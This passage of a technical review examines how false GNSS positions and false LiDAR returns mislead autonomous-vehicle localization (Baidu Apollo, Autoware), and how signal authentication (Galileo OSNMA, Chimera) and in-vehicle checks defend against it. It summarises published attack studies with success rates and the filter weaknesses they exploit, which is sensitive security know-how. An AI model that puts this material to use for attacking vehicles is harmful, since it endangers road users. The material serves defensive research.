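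The case for the two causes is still fairly good, because the equations also predict both effects, and both appeared in the noise-free experiments when Shen and colleagues changed the uncertainties directly. The evidence that motion is unimportant is much weaker. A single short drive may contain too little variety of motion to reveal an effect, and changing the IMU readings did affect the error in the noise-free recording.

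### What the success rates measure

Shen and colleagues next designed an attack that exploits the take-over effect without access to the filter's internal values, and tested it on six recordings. On average across the recordings, 98.6% of runs produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and 95.9% produced one large enough to put it in the wrong lane. They report that every recording had a rate of at least 97% for leaving the road and at least 91.3% for entering the wrong lane, although their detailed results give 91.1% for the wrong lane in one recording.

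The study counted a car as being in the wrong lane only when the whole car had crossed the lane line. A car of width C centered in a lane of width L has to move sideways by (L + C)/2 to do so, which is 2.405 m on the study's local road and 2.855 m on its highway.

These rates are far higher than the 24% of windows in which the earlier search reached 0.895 m, but the two figures measure different things. The search covered one short window at a time. Each run of the attack lasted much longer, so it was more likely to include a period of low confidence, and it counted as a success if the error reached the required size at any point.

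Once a take-over began, the average success rate stayed above 91% even when Shen and colleagues raised the required error to 10 m. Correct map matches evidently did little to limit the error after the filter had started to reject them.

The success rates describe how the filter responds to false positions, not the chance that someone could cause the same error on a real road. Shen and colleagues inserted the false positions in software and assumed that a real receiver would accept the counterfeit signals and report its usual uncertainty. The cost and the legal restrictions on GNSS spoofing kept them from testing a real car.

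They also reported the best result for each of the six recordings out of 180 combinations of settings. The best combination was different for each one, so nobody could have known it beforehand. In a fairer test, they chose the settings on four recordings and applied them to a fifth. The average success rates were 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the wrong lane. These rates are still high, but all five recordings came from the same vehicle, so the test measures how well the settings carry over to another road but doesn't show whether they would work on another car.

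Only the Sunnyvale recording included real map matching. The other five came from KAIST Complex Urban, a driving dataset without the detailed map that Apollo's matcher needs. Shen and colleagues used the true positions in place of the missing map matches and gave these positions a typical, constant uncertainty. They argue that this made take-overs harder, because real map matching is sometimes much less certain. They also chose the three local recordings in which the filter was most confident, out of 18 suitable ones.

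Both choices support the claim that the rates are not inflated, but they make the results harder to explain. Map matching was perfect in these five recordings and its stated uncertainty never changed, so a rise in that uncertainty cannot have caused the take-overs. Noise in the GNSS and IMU data or the car's changing motion probably contributed.

Shen and colleagues had assumed that a wrong position would move the car by the same distance in the opposite direction. They tested this on the Sunnyvale recording by running Apollo's controller and adjusting the sensor data to follow its steering. The attack's success rates fell only slightly, from 98.0% to 97.0% for leaving the road and from 97.0% to 93.9% for entering the wrong lane. In a simulator that ran the full Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another.

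It is unclear how many other systems have the same weakness, because Apollo's was the only production-grade filter that Shen and colleagues could obtain. They also tested two filters designed for general robotics, and the attack succeeded every time on both. But those filters had errors of more than a metre on the same recording even without interference, and random false positions alone took the simulated car off the road in over 95% of runs. The attack's success on them is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a well-tuned commercial system.

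Shen and colleagues could not tell whether cars from companies such as Waymo were vulnerable. They also left open whether particle filters or other outlier tests would do better. While the car is moving, the filter in Autoware's default design does not use GNSS positions, so it avoids this particular problem.

### Later findings on the car's motion

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between a car's motion and take-overs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Ghost Navigator*, reporting that the car's motion substantially affects how far false GNSS positions can pull the estimate. The filter's motion model depends on the measured motion, so a change in motion can alter the covariance and therefore the weight of each input.

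The later result is more convincing on this point because it comes from experiments that deliberately varied the motion, while the earlier conclusion came from correlations within one drive. The later result adds a cause but does not rule out the other two. Low confidence can still make a take-over more likely, even if it is not always necessary.

In a 2025 study, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also repeated the 2020 attack on a recording from Baidu. They added errors to the false positions to make the test more realistic, and the attack succeeded only 59.5% of the time in making the car leave the road and 45.5% in putting it in the wrong lane. Shen and colleagues had run a similar check with three times the normal error and obtained 84.3% and 74.2%. The tests were not identical, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues were comparing the older attack with a new one of their own. Still, the range of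 results shows that the original 97% depends heavily on test conditions.

Unlike the earlier study, the 2025 study used a physical vehicle running Apollo. False positions made it steer into the kerb. As in 2020, the researchers inserted these positions in software and transmitted no counterfeit signals. The vehicle's top speed was 4.5 m/s (16 km/h), and the tests took place inside a research institute, on new roads not yet open to the public. The experiment therefore confirms that a real car follows the wrong estimate at low speed, but it did not test higher speeds.

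Zhang, Cheng and colleagues write that Apollo used this fusion system from version 2.0 to version 10.0, so the weakness was not confined to an early release. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that checking whether a system's internal numbers agree may not be enough to show that GNSS is trustworthy.

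### How companies responded

Before publishing the 2020 study, Shen and colleagues contacted 29 companies that were developing or testing self-driving cars. According to UC Irvine, 17 replied that they were investigating the problem, and one of them was working on a fix. A few companies had already installed some protection against GNSS spoofing. Shen said such measures make an attack harder but do not remove the underlying weakness.

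The replies show that many companies took the finding seriously, but not how many had a vulnerable filter, since a company could investigate and find that its own design was unaffected. The 12 companies missing from the count may or may not have had the same weakness.

In a January 2021 account, Shen and colleagues gave the same figures and advised companies to keep safety drivers in their cars. They also recommended systems that detect a false position and bring the car to an emergency stop. According to a later UC Irvine profile of Qi Alfred Chen, the study's senior author, his research has led more than 30 companies to investigate vulnerabilities, and some have confirmed work on fixes. That total covers all his work on self-driving systems, including perception and planning, so it does not show how many companies changed their localization filters. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also sent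 their findings to the affected system's developers before publication.

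## When the map-matching position is the false one

Map matching can also give the filter a false position, even when no one interferes with the car, as in Baidu's test on the repaved road. Wan and colleagues compared four versions of the LiDAR matcher there and on an ordinary route. They left GNSS out, so it could not correct a bad match.

| Version of the matcher | Largest error, ordinary route | Largest error, repaved route | Errors under 0.3 m, repaved route |
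|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected intensity only | 1.09 m | 11.93 m | 92.72% |
| With better heading estimation | 0.46 m | 12.77 m | 95.68% |
| With height added at a fixed weight | 0.34 m | 8.02 m | 95.89% |
| With height added at an adaptive weight | 0.31 m | 0.32 m | 99.99% |

On the repaved route, the version that used only intensity was off by at least 0.3 m in about one of every 14 positions. Better heading estimation cut the largest error by more than half on the ordinary route but did not reduce it on the repaved one, where the software was still matching against a brightness pattern that no longer existed.

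The matcher returned a position anyway, because it works from the highest peaks in its search grid, even if the best cell fits poorly. One wrong match can also shift the grid for the next scan, which may explain how the error reached 12 m.

Adaptive weighting removed the large errors on this route, but it weights each cue by how narrow its peak is. A cue with one narrow peak in the wrong place would therefore still get a high weight.

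### How a scan matcher finds a position

NDT, the method in Autoware, summarizes the laser points in each cube of the map as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance C. *WIP* (Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025), a study from Waseda University, describes how a widely used implementation improves its starting guess. The implementation scores how well each scan point fits the nearby cubes and adds up the scores. It then solves H Δp = −g, where g and H are the slope and curvature of the total score, to get a small correction Δp to the position and orientation. It repeats these steps until the corrections become negligible.

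In simplified form, a scan point x adds this amount to the score:

exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

Suppose the mapped points of a wall have a standard deviation of 0.1 m at right angles to its surface. A scan point exactly on the wall adds 1 to the score. A point 0.1 m away adds 0.61, one 0.3 m away adds 0.011, and one 0.5 m away adds almost nothing. At that distance the score is practically flat, so the software can't use its slope to work out which way to move the scan. Scan points with no mapped cube nearby have no effect.

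Autoware.Auto's *NDT Failure Analysis*, from an earlier branch of the Autoware project, warns that NDT is reliable only if it starts within a certain distance and angle of the true position.

### Why a wrong match can persist

A poor starting guess can also lead to a wrong match that looks good. If identical pillars stand 10 m apart in a row and the guess is 6 m too far forward, each scanned pillar appears 6 m from its own place on the map but only 4 m from the next pillar's. The matcher will probably align each pillar with the next one, which places the car 10 m ahead of its true position. If the scan contains eight pillars and the row ends at the last of them, seven still fit the map.

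Autoware starts each match from the fused position, so an error in that position makes the next match start in the wrong place. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that a large error can therefore outlast the false data that caused it.

Map matching can also give a wrong position without false data. In *LP-LIL*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drove a four-wheeled robot that located itself with only LiDAR and an IMU. On six routes entirely inside the mapped area, they ran NDT with a starting guess from motion tracking. The typical error was between 0.13 and 0.32 m on five routes and 18.2 m on the sixth. They attribute the 18.2 m error to drift in the starting guess.

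On three other routes, the robot twice left the mapped area for more than a minute. Even after it returned, the typical NDT error was 9.1 m, 28.5 m and 48.8 m on the three routes. Niu and colleagues' own system had errors of 2 to 5 cm over the same periods. It used the same sensors, but on re-entry it searched a wide area of the map for pairs of landmarks, such as the corners of walls and columns, instead of adjusting the old position.

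A test version that never checked whether the map still applied was as accurate as the complete system on fully mapped routes. When the robot left the map, this version kept matching scans against it, and the position error passed 1,000 km on five of six routes.

Searching the whole map can fail too. Niu and colleagues' search found the position to within 0.5 m and 1° in 95.5% of about 11,800 scans. An older method based on triangles of landmarks succeeded in 67.9%, and in as few as 20.1% on one route through a multilevel car park, where repeated columns produced many false matches. The new search took 2.3 seconds per scan on a single processor core, while scans arrived every tenth of a second. The system therefore searches only at startup and when the car returns to the mapped area, and after a return it requires three successive results to agree. A convincing false match in the middle of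 a mapped street would not trigger a search.

### Directions that the surroundings leave open

A flat surface fixes the car's position only at right angles to itself. If the scan slides along a smooth wall, its points stay on the wall and the fit does not change. For position alone, software can measure how firmly a scan is held in each direction with the matrix

Λ = Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ / σ²

where uᵢ is the direction at right angles to the surface at point i, and σ is the standard deviation of the point's distance from that surface. The smallest eigenvalue of Λ belongs to the direction in which the scan can slide most easily. Niu and colleagues' system calculates a version that includes orientation, and rejects the match if this value is too small.

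Suppose a scan in a tunnel has 1,000 points on the side walls and 10 on surfaces that face along the road, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the matched position is 0.1/√1000 m, or about 3 mm, sideways and 0.1/√10 m, or about 3 cm, along the road. An error shared by the 10 points would shift the match along the road by the same amount, even though both standard deviations seem small enough for driving. The 1,000 wall points would still fit as well as before.

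*VLG-Loc* (2025) calls this sensitivity to repetitive or featureless places the main limitation of scan-based methods. It notes that three-dimensional scanners provide more to match but cost more and need more computation. Autoware's developers found the problem on a bridge, where plain NDT developed an error along the road. According to *ndt_scan_matcher*, plain NDT "is not able to recover" from this error.

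### Experiments with false laser returns

Light from another laser can add false points to a LiDAR scan or hide real ones. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how far this could move the estimated position.

In simulations with Autoware, Tanaka and colleagues falsified a small part of the scan in four scenes while the car stood still. They ran five trials of each case. The table gives the largest position error, averaged over the trials.

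| Scene | Map matching alone | Fused with IMU and speed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 m | 7.0 m |
| B | 23.9 m | 7.1 m |
| C | 13.4 m | 12.3 m |
| D | 8.7 m | 8.7 m |

Fusion with a Kalman filter removed 70% of the error in scene B but almost none in scene D. The remaining error was mostly along the road. The motion data correctly showed that the car was not moving, but the fused position shifted by at least 7 m. The filter had no other source of absolute position to correct the shift.

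The researchers then simulated two turns with position errors of 4.9 and 6.4 m. The car entered the oncoming lane in one and drove onto the sidewalk in the other, where its obstacle detection stopped it. In both cases the false position was beyond a stop line, so the car did not stop at it.

These results come from one driving system and one model of scanner. The software also thinned each scan to roughly 300–600 points, so a car with denser scans might respond differently. Tanaka and colleagues changed the simulated surroundings instead of using a laser, and they leave tests on real roads to future work.

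In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used a real laser to attack the scanner on a moving ground robot. Three localization programs had typical errors of 2.8 to 8.4 m. Only one used a stored map, and it had the smallest errors, at 2.8 m when the laser added false points and 4.2 m when it hid real ones. The map may have helped, but the programs also differed in other ways. None used an IMU or GNSS, so the test does not show how the attack would have affected a fused position.

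In the same team's simulations, the map-based program's average errors stayed below 0.5 m where useful surfaces lay in many directions around the robot, but were between 1.8 and 3.8 m where they did not. The researchers suggest that developers measure how much support the surroundings give at the sites where their robots will work, and consider adding other sensors where there is little.

The later *D-SLAMSpoof* study weakened the case for relying on rich surroundings. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) simulated a new form of false return on recorded routes with many distinct shapes. The position error reached at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for the older method. Two of the three programs they tested combined LiDAR with an IMU, so inertial data alone did not prevent the errors.

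In an indoor experiment with a real laser, the success rate was close to 100%. That figure comes from processing each recording 100 times with different random starting values, which is much weaker evidence than 100 separate experiments. All three programs tracked the robot's movement without a stored map, so they could not recover the correct position after an error. The 87.2% figure therefore does not indicate how often a car that matches against a stored map would fail. The researchers add that the method may work less well against newer scanners that vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognizable signature.

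### What a match score can miss

Tanaka and colleagues kept Autoware's default threshold for the match score, and the threshold limited the error. Without fusion, however, the score crossed the threshold only after the error had reached 8.7 m in scene D and 23.9 m in scene B.

The score adds up the fit of all the points, and many of them may fit equally well in the wrong place. In the tunnel example, the 1,000 points on the side walls add the same amount to the score wherever the scan lies along the road. *LiLi* (2026) describes how a scan in such places can move in certain directions "without affecting alignment metrics". Its method finds those directions by shifting the finished match slightly. In a real tunnel, a LiDAR and IMU system with this check tracked its position over a 430 m round trip, while the same system with a conventional check failed.

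Points on the road surface cause a similar problem, because a flat road looks much the same a few metres further on. Autoware has an option, off by default, to calculate the score without these points. According to *ndt_scan_matcher*, that score can reflect localization performance more accurately.

Raising the threshold would catch some errors sooner, but it would also reject more good matches. *Reliable-loc* (2024) points out that alignment scores are sensitive to point density, so a score can change even when the position is right. It also finds that few researchers have studied how to detect failures in LiDAR localization.

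Other checks test the position instead of the fit. *Machine Learning for LiDAR-Based Navigation System* (2022) warns that a matching process can settle on a wrong position. Its system also compares the matched position with the one predicted from inertial data. Autoware.Auto similarly recommends checking that each new position follows smoothly from the earlier ones. Like the gate, these tests can miss errors that grow slowly.

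Autoware also has a monitor that warns when the stated uncertainty of the fused position becomes too large. But with the preset covariance, an accepted false match reduces that uncertainty as much as a correct one.

Tanaka and colleagues propose dividing each scan into parts, matching each part separately and comparing the resulting positions. If the false points lie in only one part, the position calculated from it should differ from the others. They have not tested this, and each part would contain fewer surfaces for determining the position.

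### How the error differs from a false GNSS position

A false map match tends to be wrong in the direction that the surroundings constrain least, which is usually along the road, whereas a false GNSS position can be wrong in any direction on any street. On a straight road, an error along the road may have no visible effect until the next junction or bend.

If the position is wrong by a distance e along the road and the road then turns through an angle θ, the same error has a sideways component of e sin θ. For a 7 m error, this is 0.6 m after a 5° bend and 7 m after a right-angled turn. A bend also brings surfaces facing new directions into the scan, which can correct the match if the error is small enough for the matcher to find the right fit.

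Map matching and lane detection can both show that a GNSS position is wrong sideways. Lane lines help little when the map-matching position is wrong along the road, but an accurate RTK position can reveal that error. Many of the bridges and farm roads where a scan has little to match also have the open sky that suits RTK. In Autoware's bridge test, the error along the road was suppressed by turning on regularization, an option that keeps the map-matching position closer to the GNSS position. In a long tunnel, the scan may be ambiguous while the satellites are also out of view.

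None of the three studies of false laser returns included GNSS, so it remains untested whether satellite positions would have corrected the errors in a filter like Apollo's. Satellite positions might not always correct them, because the gate could reject a correct GNSS position if false matches had already moved the estimate far enough.

A camera could provide another check. Autoware has an optional method that compares painted road markings with the map, and Tanaka and colleagues expect false laser returns to affect it less. They also say researchers still need to study what a car does when its camera and LiDAR positions disagree.

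Motion sensors can also help reveal a false match. Nagata and colleagues (2026) compared the direction and speed of travel from LiDAR with those from inertial sensors and raised an alarm when they disagreed. In simulation, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the check caught 97% of the errors caused by false returns. After an alarm, the system continued on inertial data alone, which limited the sudden error but let the position drift. The researchers tuned the alarm on simulated routes and say the best settings are hard to find when the route is not known beforehand.

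## False satellite signals on real roads, and how signals can be authenticated

The researchers who tested Apollo's filter inserted false positions in software, so their results do not show whether a real receiver would accept false signals. Such signals do mislead civilian receivers, but the October 2026 reports from American roads concern stolen freight, not self-driving cars. Galileo, the European satellite system, now signs part of its signal so receivers can check where it came from.

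### Why a receiver can accept an imitation

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so their signals are very weak at ground level (Cockfield, 2026, *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale*). A signal from a transmitter on the ground can easily be stronger.

The signals' format is also public. Inside GNSS's *EUSPA, European Commission Release Galileo Receiver Guidelines* describes the documents that specify Galileo's civilian signal, which manufacturers need to build receivers. Until 2025, civilian signals carried no proof of origin, so a conventional receiver could check that a signal had the right form, but not who had sent it.

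Satellites in lower orbits could provide stronger signals. The company Xona is testing one whose signals are about 100 times as strong as those of GPS, according to Cockfield. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a given jammer would disrupt these signals over only about a tenth of the distance at which it disrupts GPS. But receivers would still need a signature to verify where a strong signal came from.

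### What has happened on roads

The European Commission (2025) reports that navigation users, including airlines, face position errors of hundreds of kilometres daily, particularly around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East. A car's filter would normally reject a sudden jump of that size at its gate, but the jump could still disrupt startup in a system like Autoware. The errors in Shen and colleagues' experiments were far smaller and harder to detect.

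In October 2026, NBC News reported that thieves had stolen more than $100 million of data-centre equipment in transit in the United States since June. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS, republished part of Ars Technica's summary of the investigation in *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026). The thieves relied largely on hacked accounts and fraudulent bookings, but in one of the largest thefts they also falsified the tracking coordinates so that nobody could follow the load.

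This summary does not make clear whether the thieves transmitted false satellite signals or altered the coordinates after the tracker had calculated them. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* describes the method as GPS signal spoofing, but it relies on the same NBC report. Signal authentication would help only if the thieves transmitted false signals.

Thieves have a reason to deceive GPS trackers. In June 2026, investigators in Illinois recovered a trailer with about $300,000 of copper wire because its tracker had kept transmitting, according to the technology site TechSpot. A jammed tracker stops reporting its position, which may raise an alarm, but a spoofed one seems to be working normally.

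Figures on cargo crime often don't separate jamming from spoofing. Mexico's government estimated in 2020 that interference devices had aided 85% of cargo thefts there, but RNTF's account of that estimate concerns jammers. RNTF also cites a survey in which 71% of shipping professionals called jamming and spoofing, taken together, a top concern. RNTF knows of no statistics on how often either occurs in American cargo theft.

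None of these accounts describes a driverless car being misled in service, but they are weak evidence that it hasn't happened. They are about theft, and the United States has no wide-area system for detecting GPS interference. If a false signal moved a car within its lane for a few seconds, the only evidence might be in the operator's logs.

### What the European Space Agency's studies found

The European Space Agency (ESA) funded two parallel studies, both completed in 2026, of positioning for driver assistance and automated driving in cars, trucks, and farm and mining machines. ESA's summary of the first study, *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL1-115 bis* (2026), names two major trends: a shift from "accuracy" to "trust" and the use of more sensors alongside GNSS.

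For that study, Säger, Mänz and Halft (2026, *ESA NAVISP EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT*) scored 24 uses that are not yet fully mature, including robotaxis, driverless trucks and automated parking, on the gap between what each use needs and what positioning technology offers. A score below 0.5 means the gap is negligible, and one above 2.5 means it blocks the use altogether.

The average score was 1.57 for technical performance and 1.86 for cost, scale and proof of safety, both in the band for strong constraints. Säger and colleagues conclude that the main gaps are in availability, robustness (which includes resistance to jamming and spoofing) and verification, "not accuracy alone". The scores are the team's own judgements, so the difference between the two averages means little.

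The Greek engineering company KENOTOM carried out the second study with the National Technical University of Athens and the mapping firm Geosystems Hellas, according to ESA's *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL1-115* (2026). KENOTOM's *NAVISP-EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT* (2026) concludes that GNSS alone does not yet keep errors within 10 cm 95% of the time with high integrity, which means reliably detecting and reporting misleading positions. Reid and colleagues calculated the same 10 cm figure for local streets. In trials in dense city streets, adding LiDAR raised the share of RTK positions with a settled wavelength count from about 14% to 30%, so the receiver still lacked full precision most of the time.

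KENOTOM lists 38 constraints on positioning. Eight concern regulation and safety, and six concern cyberattacks, though these counts do not measure how serious the constraints are.

Verification is difficult partly because many things affect a position. A separate project by the University of Warwick and its partners identified about 90 relevant attributes, from the choice of antenna to the surroundings, according to ESA's *Final Presentation available for NAVISP EL3-033* (2026).

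The two main studies reached similar conclusions under separate contracts, which makes those conclusions more credible. But both relied mainly on existing research and expert judgement rather than new road tests. ESA had also asked both contractors to recommend projects for it to fund, which gave them a reason to look for gaps.

### How Galileo signs its navigation messages

Each satellite broadcasts a navigation message that includes its orbit and clock data. Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver check that this message came from Galileo and that nobody has changed it. The process runs as follows:

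1. Before first use, the receiver stores public verification data from Galileo. It also obtains the approximate time from a source it can trust.
2. The satellites broadcast navigation data together with short codes, or tags, which Galileo computes from the data with a secret key.
3. Normally 30 seconds later, the satellites publish that key.
4. The receiver checks that the key belongs to Galileo.
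5. It uses the key to recompute the tag from the data it stored earlier. If the two tags match, the data are authentic.

*GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026), which describes a simulator for Galileo's authentication services, sets out how Galileo calculates each tag. In simplified form:

tag = trunc(MAC(K, m))

K is the secret key, and MAC is a function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without K. The message m contains the navigation data, the time, the tag's position in the broadcast, and the identities of the satellite that sends the tag and the satellite whose data the tag authenticates. A tag therefore cannot be reused for another satellite or another time. "Trunc" shortens the result, normally to 40 bits, so a random guess has about one chance in a trillion of being right.

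For step 4, Galileo uses a chain of keys in which each key determines the one published before it:

Kᵢ₋₁ = h(Kᵢ)

The function h is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so someone who knows all the published keys still cannot work out the next one. When a new key arrives, the receiver applies h repeatedly until it reaches a key it has already verified. The chain starts from a root key that carries Galileo's digital signature.

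Galileo uses tags and keys because the signal has little spare room, and they take up less of it than a full digital signature on every message would. Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, gives the spare room as 40 bits every two seconds, or 600 bits in half a minute.

The delay is essential because the same key both creates and checks a tag. Once the key is public, anyone can create a valid tag, so the receiver can trust a tag only if it arrived before the key's release. The receiver therefore needs a roughly correct clock. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* sets the permitted clock error at 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the operating mode.

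A receiver needs several messages and tags before it can calculate its first authenticated position. Galan, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2024) report that an ordinary first Galileo position typically takes 30 to 60 seconds. With OSNMA, the average is about 100 seconds in ideal conditions, even when the receiver already has the necessary keys. The wait matters most when the car starts, because afterwards the receiver can keep using verified orbit and clock data until the satellites replace them.

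### What a signed message leaves open

OSNMA authenticates the contents of the messages but not the signals' arrival times, from which the receiver measures distance. If a genuine signal arrives a microsecond late, the measured distance is 300 m too long, but the tag still matches. The clock check cannot catch this delay because it allows an error of at least 30 seconds.

Rebroadcast signals can get through this gap because a delayed copy of a real signal still contains a genuine message. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection* states that the unpredictable tags make signals "difficult to replay", especially when the receiver also runs basic consistency checks. These measures make spoofing harder but don't rule it out.

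Authentication also does not detect accidental errors, because it verifies where a message came from, not whether the resulting position is accurate. A signal that bounces off a tower still carries an authentic message, and so do the signals that a car uses with a badly surveyed reference station.

OSNMA covers even less of an RTK position, because it authenticates neither the radio wave that RTK measures nor the reference station's corrections, which arrive by a separate route. KENOTOM recommends protecting those corrections as well and considers encrypted connections for them fairly mature. OSNMA also covers only Galileo so far, so it would not have authenticated any of the satellite messages in Apollo's published design, which computes RTK from GPS, BeiDou and GLONASS.

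Galileo declared OSNMA operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed a smart tachograph that supports it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records a vehicle's journeys and its driver's working hours, so the rule protects those records rather than the vehicle's steering. The article mentions autonomous driving only as a possible future use of OSNMA.

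EUSPA's *From Testing to Operations* calls the data that tachographs receive "tamper-proof", which is fair for the navigation message but not for the position calculated from it. The service centre is more careful, stating that OSNMA neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming. The next planned steps are to authenticate more of Galileo's own data and to broadcast authentication data for GPS messages.

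### Authenticating the signal as well as the message

A receiver measures its distance from a satellite by finding the time shift at which the code in the satellite's signal matches the receiver's own copy. In ordinary civilian signals, this code is public. Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service will encrypt the code on its E6-C signal so that nobody outside Galileo can generate it in advance.

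Civilian receivers have no key for E6-C, so the service will publish short stretches of the code on the internet, encrypted with OSNMA keys that the satellites have not yet released. The receiver records the E6-C signal, waits for the right OSNMA key, decrypts the code and looks for it in the recording. If it finds the code, it can measure the distance to the satellite from a signal that only Galileo could have created.

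This goes further than OSNMA because it authenticates the signal used to measure distance. But the receiver still has to wait for the key, and it needs the code files from the internet. A late rebroadcast would contain the genuine code, so the receiver would also have to check the arrival time.

Galileo began internal tests of its Signal Authentication Service on some satellites on 3 December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. Galileo planned to encrypt the signal on all but three satellites during 2026. In July 2026, the centre still described the service as a future development.

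For GPS, the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed Chimera, which inserts encrypted markers into the code of a civilian signal. The receiver cannot recognize the markers when they arrive, so it stores the signal. It later uses a digital signature to calculate what the markers should have been and check that they were there. Chimera authenticates both the message and the code used to measure distance, but only after a delay.

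Dai, Mina and colleagues (2023), in *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication*, give three intervals between checks. A receiver working alone gets one every three minutes. One with a secure internet connection or a supplementary satellite service gets one every 1.5 or 6 seconds. At 20 m/s, with five GNSS positions a second, the intervals compare as follows:

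| Time between checks | Distance driven | Positions received before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 3.6 km | 900 |
| 6 seconds | 120 m | 30 |
| 1.5 seconds | 30 m | 7 or 8 |

Even the shortest interval is long for a car that may have only 0.3 m to spare on each side. Like the Galileo services, Chimera cannot rule out that a signal is a delayed copy of a genuine one.

In 2023, Chimera was still awaiting a test on one experimental satellite, NTS-3. The satellite launched in August 2025, but a test on one satellite is still far from a working service. An official US advisory board has also recommended an internet-based authentication service for GPS, according to RNTF's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025).

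### Using LiDAR between Chimera checks

Dai and colleagues at Stanford University tried to protect a car during the three-minute wait. Two earlier studies had used inertial sensors and wheel speeds for this. Dai's team used LiDAR to measure the car's movement between scans, without a stored map, and combined that movement with measured satellite distances in a factor graph covering the last ten seconds.

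Their software assumed that false satellite signals could not affect the LiDAR. It tested the satellite data with the sum

q = Σ eᵢ² / σ²

where eᵢ is the difference between a measured satellite distance and the one expected from the estimated position, and σ is the normal standard deviation of that measurement. Because the sum covers every satellite over ten seconds, many small discrepancies can add up to an alarm. After an alarm, the software discarded the satellite data and recalculated the last ten seconds from LiDAR alone. Each Chimera check then confirmed or overruled the test's verdict.

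The researchers used LiDAR recordings from four real drives and simulated the GPS measurements. With genuine signals, the position error stayed below 5 m. When they added a false offset that grew steadily, the test detected it in all ten runs of one experiment, after 11.2 seconds on average. By then the offset had grown to about the width of three lanes.

After detecting false signals, the car also had to rely on LiDAR alone, which drifted by a hundred metres or more in 200 seconds. In one set of trials, the largest error with the protection switched on averaged between 34 and 106 m, depending on the route. The method therefore limited the error from false signals, but left it far too large to keep a car in its lane. A car with a stored map could correct the drift, unless the false signals had already caused errors in its map matching.

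The test raised false alarms in 9 of 100 runs with genuine signals. Real streets would probably cause more, because the simulated errors were purely random and included neither reflections nor receiver clock errors. The software was also too slow for live use, because each one-second step of driving took between 1.1 and 2.6 seconds to compute.

Since then, civilian authentication has entered service on Galileo but not on GPS. Methods that accept only trusted satellite data into the fused position are still maturing. KENOTOM rates such methods, including checks based on OSNMA, at 5 to 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (systems proven in operation).

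### Checks inside the receiver

A receiver can also check for physical signs that a signal is false. These checks don't require the satellite operator's cooperation and can work between authentications.

The simplest check uses signal strength. Real signals are faint, and buildings and trees weaken them by different amounts as the car moves. Signals that suddenly become stronger, or all rise and fall together, are suspicious. But driving out from under a bridge can also strengthen many signals at once, and a false signal of ordinary strength would pass the check. KENOTOM rates a related method, which uses changes in strength to filter out reflections, at readiness level 5.

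The direction of arrival is harder to imitate. Real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, whereas false ones often come from a single transmitter. Two antennas can measure the difference because a wave from one side reaches one antenna slightly before the other. For antennas a distance D apart, the difference in the wave's phase is

Δφ = 360° × (D/λ) × sin θ

where λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the signal's direction and straight ahead of the antenna pair. At a spacing of half a wavelength, about 9.5 cm, signals from 0°, 30° and 60° give phase differences of 0°, 90° and 156°. If signals that should come from different satellites all give the same value, they probably share a source.

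This check needs extra hardware, a drawback that Dai and colleagues note in many detection methods. A single rotating antenna can replace the pair, but KENOTOM rates that version at only level 4 to 5 and proposes developing it first for farm machinery. In a city, reflections from nearby buildings would also make the measured directions less accurate.

The third check monitors the clock error that the receiver calculates along with its position. This error normally changes smoothly, but a delay shared by all the signals makes it jump, so the check can reveal some of the rebroadcasts that OSNMA misses. A cheap clock drifts enough to hide small changes, and a false change that grows slowly can also look like normal drift.

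Clock checks are especially useful at the end of a tunnel, where a receiver has to either accept or reject the first signals it picks up. KENOTOM describes a method that predicts the clock error and the car's motion through the outage, then compares the new signals with both predictions. It places this method at level 6 in one part of the study and level 7 in another.

Manufacturers can combine these checks with authentication. Engineers in PATROL, a project supported by EUSPA, built a tachograph around a receiver chip that uses OSNMA and other anti-spoofing techniques. A self-driving car could use the same combination, but the receiver would also need to pass its spoofing warnings to the car's filter. If the receiver reports only a position and a covariance, the filter may give a suspicious position the same weight as a genuine one.

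## Cross-checking the position inside the vehicle, and stopping safely

A receiver can miss a false signal, and even an authenticated signal can give a wrong position. The driving software may still catch the error by comparing the position with other data in the car. The gate checks each reading separately, so it misses lasting disagreements that are too small to make any single reading fail. Other checks add up evidence over many readings, compare estimates that use different inputs, or compare the fused position with the painted lane lines. The car also needs a safe response to an alarm, since it may have to brake from highway speed without knowing exactly where it is.

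### Adding up small disagreements

A common way to combine evidence over time is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At each reading, the software calculates

S = max(0, previous S + |r| − b)

where r is the residual, the difference between two values that should agree, and b is an allowance for ordinary disagreement. S starts at zero, and the software raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold.

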